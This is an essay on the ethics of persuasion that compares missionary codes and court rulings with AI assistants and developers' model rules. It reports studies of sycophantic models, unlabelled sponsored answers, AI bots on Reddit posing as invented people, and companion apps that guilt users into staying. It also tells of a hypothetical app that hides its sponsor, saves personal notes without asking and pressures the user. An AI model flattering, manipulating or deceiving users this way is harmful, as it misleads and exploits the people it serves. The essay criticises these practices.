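The phrase "better lifestyle" causes a further problem, because many low-caste converts change religion to escape caste. In 1956 B. R. Ambedkar, who had led the drafting of India's constitution, converted to Buddhism in Nagpur with hundreds of thousands of other Dalits, members of the castes once called untouchable. They expected a better life in a religion that rejected caste. A law against inducement ought to distinguish that benefit, which came from the religion itself, from the landlord's discount, which has nothing to do with Methodism.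 Anyone organising a similar ceremony today in Nagpur, which is now in Maharashtra, would have to give sixty days' notice and be careful about what they promised.

The Supreme Court has not yet decided whether the newer laws are valid, and until it does, the 1977 decision stands. D'Souza complained in August 2026 that a challenge had been waiting for six years. In October the court agreed to hear the case against Chhattisgarh's law together with those against Uttar Pradesh's and Rajasthan's, according to Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court issues notice on plea against Chhattisgarh anti-conservation law* (2026) (the headline means "anti-conversion"). In Maharashtra, a 70-year-old Islamic scholar has asked the Bombay High Court to strike down the new Act or confine it to real force, fraud or coercion. He argues that the terms "better lifestyle" and "divine healing" would make ordinary charity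 and religious discussion illegal, according to Joshi's *Maharashtra anti-conversion law challenged before Bombay High Court* (2026).

Elected governments can find anti-conversion laws hard to repeal. In June 2023, Karnataka's cabinet decided to abolish the law that its political opponents had passed a year earlier. Hirehalli (2026) reports in *Congress dilemma over Karnataka's anti-conversion Act* that the law was still in force in late November 2026, while Christian and Muslim groups were demanding its repeal and a Hindu nationalist organisation was warning against it.

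### A randomised trial in the Philippines

Experiments can partly answer whether missionary teaching makes poor people better off. *Randomizing Religion* (Bryan, Choi and Karlan, 2021) tested this with an evangelical charity that runs classes for very poor Filipino households. The full programme combined lessons on Protestant values and theology with practical lessons on health and earning a living. The researchers randomly assigned communities to the full programme, the practical lessons only, the religious lessons only, or nothing, so they could measure the effect of the religious teaching separately from that of the practical help. The religious part took half an hour a week for 15 weeks, and the main analysis covered 6,276 households.

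Six months after the classes ended, households that had been offered the religious lessons were more religious and had higher incomes than the others. They did not work significantly more, consume more or report greater satisfaction with life, and they rated their relative economic position lower. Bryan and colleagues suggest that the lessons may have raised incomes by increasing grit, though they call that analysis exploratory. At 30 months, these households were no longer more religious than the others, but they were still less likely to be Catholic and more likely to be Protestant. Evidence that they were consuming more by then was mixed.

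The trial is good evidence that seven and a half hours of teaching can change some people's religious affiliation for years, even without extra practical help. It didn't test the effect of a bribe, because no group had to believe anything to receive aid. Testing that would require offering food or money for conversion, which the aid codes forbid and an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve. A survey also can't establish whether the new Protestants were convinced by the doctrine, liked the pastor or enjoyed the company.

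The income result also makes the ban on promising a "better lifestyle" look odd. A preacher in Manila who told poor families that such classes might raise their income would have some evidence for the claim. He should also tell them that, six months later, the families in the trial felt poorer compared with other people. Honest information about the effects of joining a religion can give people a good reason to consider it, even if it is no evidence that the religion is true.

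### Free access and companionship

An AI company can give its users things they value. The landlord's case suggests asking whether a user would lose the benefit if she reached a different conclusion. If so, the benefit rewards her for believing; otherwise, it only gives her a reason to keep listening.

Free access to a chatbot normally gives people a reason to keep listening but not to agree, because they can disagree with it and still use it the next day. A church could turn access into an inducement by giving the full version of its prayer app only to users who declared their faith. A political party could do the same by offering free tutoring only to its supporters' children. A developer can avoid this by never making price or features depend on a user's opinions.

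Companionship is more valuable to a lonely person than a discount. A companion app that is equally friendly to believers and atheists is not paying anyone to believe, although the user may spend a lot of time with it. If it is warm when he agrees about religion and distant when he doesn't, then affection has become the reward, as it would if Ruth stopped running with Daniel because he wouldn't come to church. An app could learn to do this without instructions. Testers could look for it by having the same simulated user accept the app's view in one conversation and reject it in another, and comparing how kindly the app replied. (An app that resists when users try to say goodbye has a different fault, which concerns persistence.)

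Thiessen's principle still applies when the benefit is only a reason to listen. A man with no other companionship can't easily give up the app, so its operator should be more careful about using it to promote anything.

### Flattery

Sycophancy is an unusual inducement because it rewards people for what they already think. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than humans did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own, flattering answers left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. Participants also rated those answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

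Flattery is thus a reward for believing as well as a reason to keep listening. But a missionary who flatters someone is trying to lead him to a particular belief, while a sycophantic assistant is not, and may praise a man's doubts about his faith one day and his devotion the next. Its flattery becomes an inducement to convert only if it favours one side, for example if the assistant calls his questions brave when they lead away from the church and confused when they lead back.

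The commercial motive is similar in both cases, because people return to a product that makes them feel clever. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering, and said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. The model in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned to manipulate people from the same kind of feedback. An assistant can avoid flattery and still be warm, just as a teacher can encourage a student while marking a wrong answer wrong.

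### Advertisements and sponsored answers

In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States, for adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers, prevent them from influencing what ChatGPT wrote, and not show them near sensitive subjects such as mental health and politics. If OpenAI keeps those promises, the arrangement resembles a free lunch in a hall with posters on the walls. Diners can ignore the posters, whereas the missionaries made poor Russians sit through a service before their meal. However, people on more expensive plans don't see the advertisements, so poorer users are more likely to see them. Under Thiessen's principle that is a reason for extra care, and keeping advertisements away from conversations about mental health is a sensible example.

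In a sponsored answer, by contrast, somebody pays for the assistant to recommend a product or opinion. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this in *GenAI Advertising* with 179 people, who used a chatbot with no advertisements, with labelled ones or with unlabelled ones woven into its answers. The participants had trouble noticing the advertisements and rated the answers with unlabelled ones more highly. When they learned what the chatbot had been doing, they found it manipulative and intrusive. The experiment was small and concerned products, so it can't show whether people would respond the same way to sponsored opinions about religion.

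By the test of who loses what, a sponsored answer isn't an inducement to the user, because the payment goes to her adviser and she receives nothing for agreeing. Suppose a church paid for an assistant to recommend its grief group whenever someone asked how to cope with a death. The group might be excellent and free, and nobody would have offered a widow anything in exchange for her faith. But she would be taking advice from an assistant paid to favor that church over the local hospice, much like a patient whose doctor earns a commission on one brand of pill. The rules against allurement would not help her, because they were written for gifts to the convert.

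## What must a persuader disclose, and when must it stop?

If the widow knew that a church was paying for her assistant's advice, she could discount the advice or ask somebody else. Most of the codes' rules about honesty are meant to help people protect themselves in this way. But a persuader can be honest about one thing and hide another, and even a completely honest persuader has no right to keep talking after the listener has had enough.

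### Speaker, sponsor and aim

A listener may want to know who is speaking, for whom, and why. A man on the doorstep who says he is a Jehovah's Witness has more or less answered all three questions. A telephone canvasser who gives her real name but not the party that pays her has hidden her sponsor. A church worker hides his aim if he names his church but invites a neighbour to "just a film" without saying that a sermon will follow.

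In 1979 two Unification Church recruiters in San Francisco hid their affiliation from David Molko, a recent law graduate. They described themselves as part of an international community of socially conscious people and invited him to dinner. When he asked whether they had a religious connection, they said no. Molko went from the dinner to a rural camp and learned which church it was only after he had begun its programme. He joined, left some months later and sued. In *Molko v. Holy Spirit Association* (1988), the Supreme Court of California allowed his fraud claim to proceed. The court could do so without ruling on the church's doctrines because the claim was about a lie that recruiters had told an outsider to get him to attend.

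The lie may have mattered even though Molko stayed for a while after he learned the truth, because by then he had eaten with the recruiters, listened to their lectures and made friends among them. If he had heard the church's name on the street, he might have ended the conversation. Mrs Kyriakaki similarly said she would not have let her visitors in had she known who they were. A persuader therefore has to disclose early, before the listener has much to lose by walking away.

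The best excuse for a religious group to hide its name is that people are prejudiced against it. Newspapers had made the Unification Church so notorious that some people would have refused to listen to anyone who mentioned it, and Jehovah's Witnesses in Greece risked arrest. This may justify some reticence, since a convert doesn't have to tell every colleague her religion, but it can't justify giving a false answer to a direct question or letting a stranger leave for a weekend at the church's camp without saying who runs it. The World Council of Churches, Pontifical Council for Interreligious Dialogue and World Evangelical Alliance say that Christians who resort to deception "betray the gospel".

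### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team posted AI-written comments there from dozens of accounts. The researchers reviewed the comments before posting them (Willison, 2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*) but did not tell the forum about the experiment.

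The Decoder counted 1,783 comments, which received 137 "deltas", or about one for every thirteen comments. A poster gives a delta to a comment that has changed or seriously challenged their view. The bots therefore influenced people who didn't know they were in an experiment, though the count alone can't show whether the bots did better than the forum's human members.

404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the bots also posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Inventing these identities is worse than leaving out a label, because readers can examine an argument about policing without knowing who wrote it, but they have to take the writer's word for a personal experience.

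The moderators told the forum about the experiment in late April 2025 and complained, among other things, that nobody had given informed consent. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but said the lead researcher had received a warning. A university spokeswoman told The Washington Post (2025) that a faculty ethics committee had reviewed the wider project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political discussion. The forum experiment was one of the project's four studies.

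The university then promised to investigate and review how it assesses such projects, and said the researchers had decided not to publish, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). Reddit announced formal legal demands against the researchers. The moderators wrote that "people do not come here to discuss their views with AI" and argued that the experiment was unnecessary because OpenAI had studied persuasion using the forum's data without experimenting on people without their consent.

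The researchers faced a real difficulty, because people may react differently to a comment if they know it comes from a bot. Their subjects had also asked for arguments against their views, but they had asked other people, who were supposed to be taking part in the same discussion. Studying persuasion does not require inventing a rape victim. Velez and colleagues later tested hidden persuasion on people they had recruited to use an assistant, which kept the topic secret without involving people who had not signed up.

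### Does a label weaken the message?

One reason to label AI-written messages is that labels might make readers harder to persuade. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested this on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). Each participant read a GPT-4o message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

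Support for the policies rose by almost 10 points out of 100 on average. The label did not significantly change this increase, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they would share it. Participants had noticed the label, since about 95 percent of those told that an AI wrote the message believed it. But older people responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

Other experiments have had mixed results. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people found arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written, especially when the supposed human was an expert. In another, the label hardly mattered if the message suited the reader's personality. Gallegos and colleagues suspect that their messages stayed persuasive when labelled as AI-written because they relied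 on evidence and logic, which readers can assess no matter who wrote the message. By that reasoning, a label should matter more when the message is a personal story, as it often was on r/changemyview.

Labels will therefore probably not make people resistant to AI persuasion, but they also let people avoid a conversation they don't want. Participants in a survey experiment have already agreed to read the messages they are shown, whereas a member of r/changemyview who saw "written by AI" could have scrolled past.

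In these experiments, researchers also told participants only what kind of author had written the message, never that a drug company or political party had paid for it. ChatGPT became less persuasive when people thought it was partisan, so disclosing the sponsor may well affect readers more than disclosing that an AI wrote the message.

### What Article 50 requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people learn, by the start of the first exchange, that they are dealing with an AI. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a sentence in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is calling the system an "assistant". One prominent notice will usually do, but companion apps and systems that talk to people in distress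 will probably need to repeat it. Every system has to disclose what it is when a user asks.

A company can leave out the notice if the user is obviously talking to an AI. The European Commission wants this exception limited to cases with "almost no doubt left". Companies can't rely on it for a product that children or confused elderly people may use.

Article 50 also requires companies to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, and those who use AI to write texts informing the public about matters of public interest must say so. The second rule doesn't apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so a newspaper whose editor approves each AI-written article needs no label. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.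 Breaches can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its yearly worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small firms.

The European Commission also exempts systems that researchers develop and run solely for scientific research. Its example is an experiment on whether people can tell an AI's speech from a human's. Someone who repeated the Zurich experiment today might therefore be exempt from Article 50, but would still have to follow data protection law and the ordinary rules of research ethics.

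The guidelines go further than the Act's plain wording on sponsors. They say that AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, must disclose whom they are acting for as well as that they are AI. An AI agent negotiating with a tenant for a landlord would have to name the landlord. But the instruction concerns agents, and a chatbot that merely answers questions about God or immigration can apparently comply by disclosing that it is an AI. A separate EU regulation requires paid political advertisements to name their sponsor, though there is no equivalent for religious persuasion.

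### Chatbots that speak as Jesus

Anné Verhoef, a philosopher at North-West University in South Africa, questioned five of the most popular chatbots that speak as Jesus. They answer in the first person, as God. North-West University's *The new artificial intelligence gospel*, a summary of the work, reports that no church created or endorsed any of them. They belong to companies that earn money from advertising and, in some cases, subscriptions. One, Text with Jesus, charges $50 a year. The company behind another, Ask Jesus, claims the chatbot gained 30,000 monthly users in three days.

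Few users can believe they have reached Jesus himself, and some of the products have names like AI Jesus. If a user in Europe asked a chatbot whether it was really Jesus, the company would have to make sure it said it was an AI. But a woman who asks AI Jesus whether to go back to her husband may not know that no church endorses the answer, or that the company earns more if she keeps asking. The Redeemed Christian Church of God's chatbot, Apostle Stephen, is more open in this respect, because its users know whose views they will get.

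Verhoef fears that such products will drift towards whatever teaching is most popular with users. That fear is reasonable given how the companies make money, but the summary gives no example of an answer that advertising changed. Speaking as Jesus can also be innocent. An actor who plays him in a passion play deceives nobody, and some Christians may find that a talking character helps them think about the Gospels. But the actor keeps to a script that the audience can judge, and he doesn't answer individual people's questions about their marriages.

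Telling users only that they are talking to an AI is therefore not enough when knowing its sponsor or aim would change how much they trusted its advice. A better notice for a Jesus chatbot would state in one sentence that a company makes it and earns money from advertising, and that no church has checked its answers. Much longer notices would not inform users, because people stop reading them.

An AI's aim can be harder to disclose than its sponsor. An operator that tells its shopping assistant to favour the house brand can disclose that instruction. But a model may also have picked up a tendency in training that nobody chose, such as steering users towards one religion. A developer can't disclose a tendency it doesn't know about, but it can test for such tendencies and publish what it finds.

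### The right to be left alone

A man may understand who a missionary is and what she wants, and still not want to talk to her. He can refuse to answer the door, but it is less clear whether his town can ban such visits to everyone. In *Velev and Others v. Bulgaria*, decided on 9 June 2026, the European Court of Human Rights found that a town's ban on door-to-door religious propaganda violated religious freedom, although the judges were prepared to accept that the town had a legitimate aim, according to Religion Clause's *European Court of Human Rights Rules in Favor of Jehovah's Witnesses* (2026). A town shouldn't ban these visits because some residents dislike them, since others may welcome them.

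For AI, this favours letting each user choose a setting rather than imposing a general ban. Someone who never wants to hear about religion should only have to tell an assistant once, and a teenager who is curious about Islam can still ask about it.

The codes set no limit on the number of approaches, and neither did the judges in *Larissis*, although one airman had counted about eighty conversations. A simple rule would be that after a clear refusal, only the listener may reopen the subject. This is rather strict for missionaries. People sometimes say no because they're busy, and a Jehovah's Witness who tries the same house again after three years is hardly harassing anyone. Each visit also takes up part of her afternoon, which limits how many she makes. The strict rule suits chatbots better, because another attempt costs the operator almost nothing and the user can reopen the subject at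 any time by typing a sentence.

An AI should treat a user's refusal as covering only what the user refused. A man who tells his assistant to drop the subject of God still wants to hear that two medicines he takes are dangerous together.

### Time to reflect

A listener who says yes may still need time to reflect. The churches' 2011 rule on allowing this time is meant to ensure "full personal freedom". Much earlier, the *Apostolic Tradition*, a set of church rules usually dated to the third century, required three years of instruction before baptism, though keen converts could finish sooner.

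Some evangelists object to waiting on biblical grounds. In the Book of Acts, Philip baptises an Ethiopian official on the day they meet, and an evangelist who thinks an unbaptised man could die tonight won't want to make him wait until Easter. But the rule delays only the formal change of religion. The man can believe, pray and come to church in the meantime, and if he is dying, many churches will baptise him at once.

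It matters whom the delay is for. The churches' rule makes converts wait for their own benefit, while Maharashtra's sixty days' notice makes them wait so that others can object.

Experimental evidence supports applying the rule to AI. In the British political experiments, more than half of GPT-4o's effect on opinions had disappeared after a month, so someone who acts at the end of a conversation does so when the effect is strongest. EU law gives online shoppers fourteen days to cancel most purchases, but people can't take back a resignation letter or a quarrel with their parents, so in cases like these the pause has to come before they act.

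A waiting period could easily become patronising. A woman who has thought for five years about leaving her church, and wants help with the letter, shouldn't have to convince a chatbot that she has reflected. It would be better to restrict the persuader. An assistant that has just argued for a serious step shouldn't offer to carry it out in the same conversation. The woman can get help with her letter right away, as long as the assistant hasn't argued for her leaving.

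### Doorstep notes and chatbot memory

Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland used to take notes after their visits, so that whoever called next would know something about the household. According to Courthouse News, the information at issue included names, physical descriptions and people's social and economic position. Law & Religion UK's *Door-to-door evangelism and data protection* recounts that Finland's data protection ombudsman said in 2000 that they needed people's consent for this. After a complaint in 2011, the country's Data Protection Board gave the organisation six months to comply. The Witnesses replied that the organisation had no filing system, and that any notes its members kept were for personal use.

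The case reached the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in July 2018. The judges held that preaching door to door is not a purely personal activity, so the exemption for private records did not apply. Handwritten notes came under data protection law if their arrangement made it easy to look people up for a later visit. They also held that the organisation could share responsibility for the notes even if it never saw them, because it organised and encouraged the preaching.

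The Witnesses then complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the consent rule violated their religious freedom. In *Jehovah's Witnesses v. Finland* (2023), the court unanimously ruled against them, finding nothing arbitrary in how Finland had followed the Court of Justice. The press release on the judgment, *Obtaining consent for Jehovah's Witnesses' collecting of personal data* (2023), adds that the Finnish authorities had correctly balanced the Witnesses' interests against other people's. The Witnesses could still preach door to door and make return visits, but they needed people's consent before recording personal data about them.

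Many AI assistants now remember information between conversations. This differs somewhat from a visitor taking notes about a householder after leaving, because the user has usually typed the information herself and often wants the assistant to keep it. But she agreed to this for a particular purpose, so if she mentions her miscarriage while asking about sick leave, she hasn't agreed to let the assistant bring it up a month later to interest her in a church. An operator that wants to use memories for persuasion should ask for that permission separately.

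The ruling on responsibility applies well to AI assistants. A company that designs an assistant's memory and profits from its use can't reasonably say that the assistant's notes are a private matter between the assistant and the user, even if no employee reads them.

A persuader needs some record of refusals to know when to stop. The Finnish congregations kept a list of people who had asked for no more visits. Without it, a new preacher would knock on the same door the next month. An assistant likewise has to remember that a user doesn't want to discuss religion, but it can do that without remembering why.

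### When the user says goodbye

Some companion apps make it difficult to leave a conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o play a user on six popular apps. After four exchanges, GPT-4o said goodbye, and the researchers classified the app's reply. They collected 200 replies from each app.

Five of the apps tried to keep the user from leaving in an average of 37 percent of cases. The rates were 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth, a mental wellbeing app called Flourish, never did this, so a companion app can evidently let users leave.

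The most common tactic, a fairly mild one, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the user was abandoning the chatbot, or described physically holding the user back. An audit of replies can't show whether anyone at these companies wrote such lines deliberately or the models learned them in training.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. They varied only the companion's reply to the goodbye. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

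| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm (in words) | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
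| Pleading that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The hint kept people chatting by making them curious, while the other replies mostly kept them typing out of annoyance or politeness, not enjoyment. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three-quarters of them the person said again that they wanted to go. In another experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a long attachment.

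The participants were paid and talking to a stranger, and keeping them an extra minute and a half is a small harm that would be very hard to call significant under Article 5. It is more troubling that the hint kept people longest, yet those who read it in the separate experiment were no more inclined than readers of the neutral farewell to give up the app, complain about it to others or think the company deserved to be sued. Nor were those who read "You're leaving already?" Although users may punish a companion that grabs their arm, a company has little commercial reason to stop using curiosity to keep them.

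A simple rule is that the app should say goodbye when the user does, unless the user is in danger. It shouldn't wish a cheerful good night to someone who has just said that she plans to kill herself.

### One evening with a meditation app

Owen, a hypothetical user with insomnia, downloads a free meditation app from a small religious movement. The opening screen says that Sol, its coach, is an AI, which probably satisfies Article 50, but it doesn't mention the movement. Owen doesn't know the app's sponsor or its aim, so when Sol asks what he thinks happens after death, he assumes the question is part of the relaxation.

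After twenty minutes Owen asks who made the app. Sol names the movement and says that it hopes some users will come to its retreats. The answer is honest but late, because Owen has already talked about his divorce. He says he doesn't want to hear about religion, and Sol goes back to the breathing exercises, as it should. It saves a note not to raise the subject again, which is a proper use of memory. Without asking him, it also saves a note for the movement's staff that he is divorced and lonely. The Finnish Witnesses lost their case over similar notes.

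Later Owen asks what people do at a retreat. Sol can answer because he brought the subject up again himself, and it does so accurately. It then recommends that he go, tells him the last place will be gone by morning and offers to book it, which leaves him no time to think. When Owen says he is going to bed, Sol replies that it has noticed something about him that it hasn't mentioned yet, and he stays up another 15 minutes to find out what it is.

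## Should an AI assistant try to change people's minds on contested questions at all?

Even if Sol, the meditation coach, had named the religious movement behind it on its opening screen, kept no notes on Owen for the staff and let him go when he said good night, it would still have been trying to convert him to the movement's religion. The missionary codes would allow this, since the churches that wrote them want converts. Many religious people don't try to convert others, and their habits may suit a general-purpose assistant better.

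### Missionaries, people who wait to be asked, and chaplains

A missionary hopes the listener will come to agree, and starts the conversation if nobody else does. Other believers explain their religion only to people who ask. Under the procedure in the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and debate, a court's judges ask a prospective convert why he wants to become a Jew when Jews are harassed and oppressed. If he persists, they teach him some of the lighter commandments and some of the weightier ones, and warn him of the penalties he will face for breaking them once he converts. They should not press him too hard, and if he accepts, they go ahead with the conversion without delay.

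The judges therefore begin by giving a prospective convert reasons not to convert. They can do this because rabbinic tradition holds that righteous Gentiles have a share in the world to come without converting. A Baptist who believes the same man is going to hell has a more urgent reason to try to convert him.

Some Hindu critics object to conversion campaigns in principle. Gandhi wrote in 1935 that he would stop all proselytising if he had the power to legislate. In a 1999 open letter to Pope John Paul II, the Hindu teacher Swami Dayananda Saraswati called conversion a form of violence because it damages families and the cultures that depend on their religion. His argument gives too little weight to the convert, who may have wanted to leave for years. Some Hindus also seek converts themselves, and the Hare Krishna movement recruits energetically. But he was right that conversion affects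 people who took no part in the conversation, and an AI assistant that talked someone out of their religion would never meet the family it affected.

Christians have disagreed about whether to seek converts among Jews. The World Council of Churches (1977) consultation in Jerusalem rejected proselytism in both its gross and "more refined forms", and asked Christians to play down their power and speak to Jews "from equal to equal". Some delegates believed they had to bear witness to Jews too. Others were convinced that Jews were already faithful to God without accepting Jesus, and the delegates recorded both views. The delegates asked for special restraint because of what Christians had done, including forced baptisms, and not because Jews were easy to persuade. By that reasoning, a powerful speaker may have to hold back even when the listener is not easy to persuade.

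A chaplain in a hospital, prison or army serves people of every belief and none, most of whom did not choose to be there. In 2004 the main American associations of chaplains and pastoral counsellors adopted a common code of ethics, which requires members to "refrain from imposing their own values and beliefs on those served". The UK Board of Healthcare Chaplaincy has a similar rule. A chaplain still has a faith of his own. He can say what it is if a patient asks, pray with a patient who wants him to, and find an imam for a patient who would prefer one.

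Chaplains do not all set the same limits on evangelism. For years, one code for the American military had chaplains promise not to recruit members of other religious bodies, but let them evangelise people who belonged to none. This protected churches from losing members to one another but did little for an atheist private. Chaplains in the American forces are officers, so he could feel the same pressure from a superior that Airman Kokkalis did.

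### The case for arguing with people

The philosopher H. E. Baber defended proselytising in a 2000 paper, and Thiessen devotes a chapter of his book to the case for it. Thiessen argues that sharing convictions is part of a person's own dignity, and that trying to talk someone out of an error honours that person. "Indifference is in the end an insult to others," he writes. If a man's friends all think he is badly wrong about something important and keep quiet to avoid conflict, they have decided either that he can't take an argument or that he isn't worth the trouble.

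Thiessen also cites John Stuart Mill, who thought that controversy over important subjects could raise even ordinary people to "something of the dignity of thinking beings". People learn by having to defend what they think. Someone who has never heard a good objection to their politics may not understand their own position very well.

This is a strong defence, and an assistant could do some of the good it describes. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, people believed less strongly after a chatbot answered their particular reasons for believing. Their relatives may have lacked the patience or knowledge to do that. An assistant that only told them that opinions differ would not have weakened their belief.

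But only part of the defence applies to AI. A person who keeps quiet about her deepest convictions gives something up, but a language model probably doesn't. Mill's argument is also hard to extend to a persuasive assistant. In the same chapter of *On Liberty*, he wrote that people must hear the other side's arguments not only from their own teachers but "from persons who actually believe them". An assistant can present the case for Catholicism and then the case against it, but neither comes from a believer in Mill's sense. And if one popular assistant persuaded most of its users of the same opinion, there would be less controversy for anyone to learn from.

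### The case against an assistant doing it

A missionary who tries to change someone's mind may end up changing his own. If the cantor's wife had known her doctrine well, she might have given Kokkinakis doubts that he would have taken to the next house. A user who out-argues an assistant usually changes nothing beyond that conversation, and the next user hears the same case. Only the developer can change the model's position for everyone. An assistant that tries to persuade therefore influences millions of people who have very little influence on it.

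This would be a problem even if every conversation were honest. The developer may well be wrong on a contested question, and as its assistant persuades more people, fewer are left to point out the mistake. Persuasion would also make the assistant less useful for everything else. Someone who knows that her assistant is trying to change her vote would also question whether to trust its advice on her pension, much as users came to view the assistant less favourably in the universal basic income experiment.

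An assistant can't avoid influencing people. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) points out that a machine trained to have no effect on beliefs would lie to stop people from changing their minds. Requiring accuracy isn't enough either, because carefully selected facts can deceive. Stray proposes "maximum equal approval", which means that as many people as possible on each side of a debate agree that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and that the same percentage of each side approves. On this view, an answer on abortion that 70 percent of each side approved of would be better than one approved of by 90 percent of one side and 40 percent of the other.

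The proposal is attractive because it allows people to change their minds. A reader may find one side's arguments better once she has seen both properly stated, without the assistant having done anything wrong. But somebody has to decide what counts as a side. This is manageable for abortion and harder for religion, where there are hundreds of groups and some are too small to survey. The proposal also gives bad results on questions like the shape of the earth, since people who think it is flat might approve only of an answer that treated their theory as respectable.

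The case against persuasion applies to an assistant that tries to lead users to a conclusion they didn't ask it to argue for. Stray's argument shows that the case can't extend to all influence.

### Rules that developers give their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the first version included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". A later version (OpenAI, 2025) has a narrower rule that the assistant must never steer users in pursuit of "an agenda of its own". Steering includes emphasizing information selectively, hiding relevant facts, and refusing to discuss a controversial topic. On a moral question such as euthanasia, the assistant should normally explain the laws, norms and cultural views involved without taking a stance. OpenAI's reason was that an assistant exists "to assist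 humanity, not to shape it".

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The document now has five core values, one of which is human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model may take a side when a user asks it to but should otherwise approach questions objectively.

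In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He quotes a useful new passage about a user who wants to send an angry email. The model can mention that the user may regret it and help them reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. That rules out the caretaker attitude that Langone considered wrong when applied to capable adults.

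Anthropic uses a comparable document, *Claude's Constitution*, in training and treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave. The constitution compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who all serve people with opposing opinions. Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and generally keep its opinions on heated political issues to itself. If a user asks for its opinion, Claude may decline to give it while admitting that it has one. This is more candid than a sample answer in the 2025 version of OpenAI's document, where the assistant, asked about affirmative action, denies having any opinions. Researchers have measured consistent leanings in many models, so a flat denial may mislead people.

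Google's guidelines for its Gemini app are similar. If a user asks for an opinion without sharing their own, Gemini should answer with a range of views.

All three companies give their assistants something like the chaplain's role by default. This restraint is welcome, but the comparison leaves out the chaplain's accountability. A patient can complain about a hospital chaplain, and the hospital can dismiss him. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* objects to comparing Claude with a professional on these grounds, because Claude has no licence to lose and no liability for a bad decision. Anthropic is still responsible for Claude, since it can retrain the model and answer for it in court, but no independent body can bar the model from practising.

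The role isn't neutral about everything, either. A critique in Lawfare, a website on law and security, calls the constitution's values Western and liberal because the document gives so much weight to privacy, self-determination and individual wellbeing. Swami Dayananda might have agreed. If a religion belongs to a family and its ancestors, helping a nineteen-year-old reach her own conclusion about it already favours one side. The developers could reply that any other policy would let the family decide for her, which is a good reply but one that itself relies on liberal values.

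### Settled facts, safety and people who want an argument

The companies make exceptions to this reserve for settled questions, which the assistant doesn't have to present as open. In the 2025 version of its rules, OpenAI asked for plain, evidence-based answers about the shape of the earth and a clear statement that slavery is wrong. The assistant could explain that a theory has no factual support, but should not try to persuade the user. Anthropic tells Claude to state clear evidence plainly even when some people won't welcome it. Stating the evidence plainly is often the most persuasive thing an assistant can do, so in practice OpenAI's rule mainly forbids pressing the point after the user has heard it.

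Safety concerns justify more intervention. In the 2025 version, OpenAI tells the assistant to discourage a user who says he is thinking of joining the Islamic State group, though without lecturing him. In this case, OpenAI does want its model to change someone's mind. Anthropic requires Claude to give basic safety information or refer users to emergency services when a life is at risk, whatever the operator has instructed.

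In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the capabilities it considers dangerous enough to need special precautions. The concern is that someone could misuse a model to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. This is a sensible risk to watch for, but the framework doesn't cover how an assistant should talk about religion. A model that gently nudged every user towards vegetarianism would probably fall far below the threshold.

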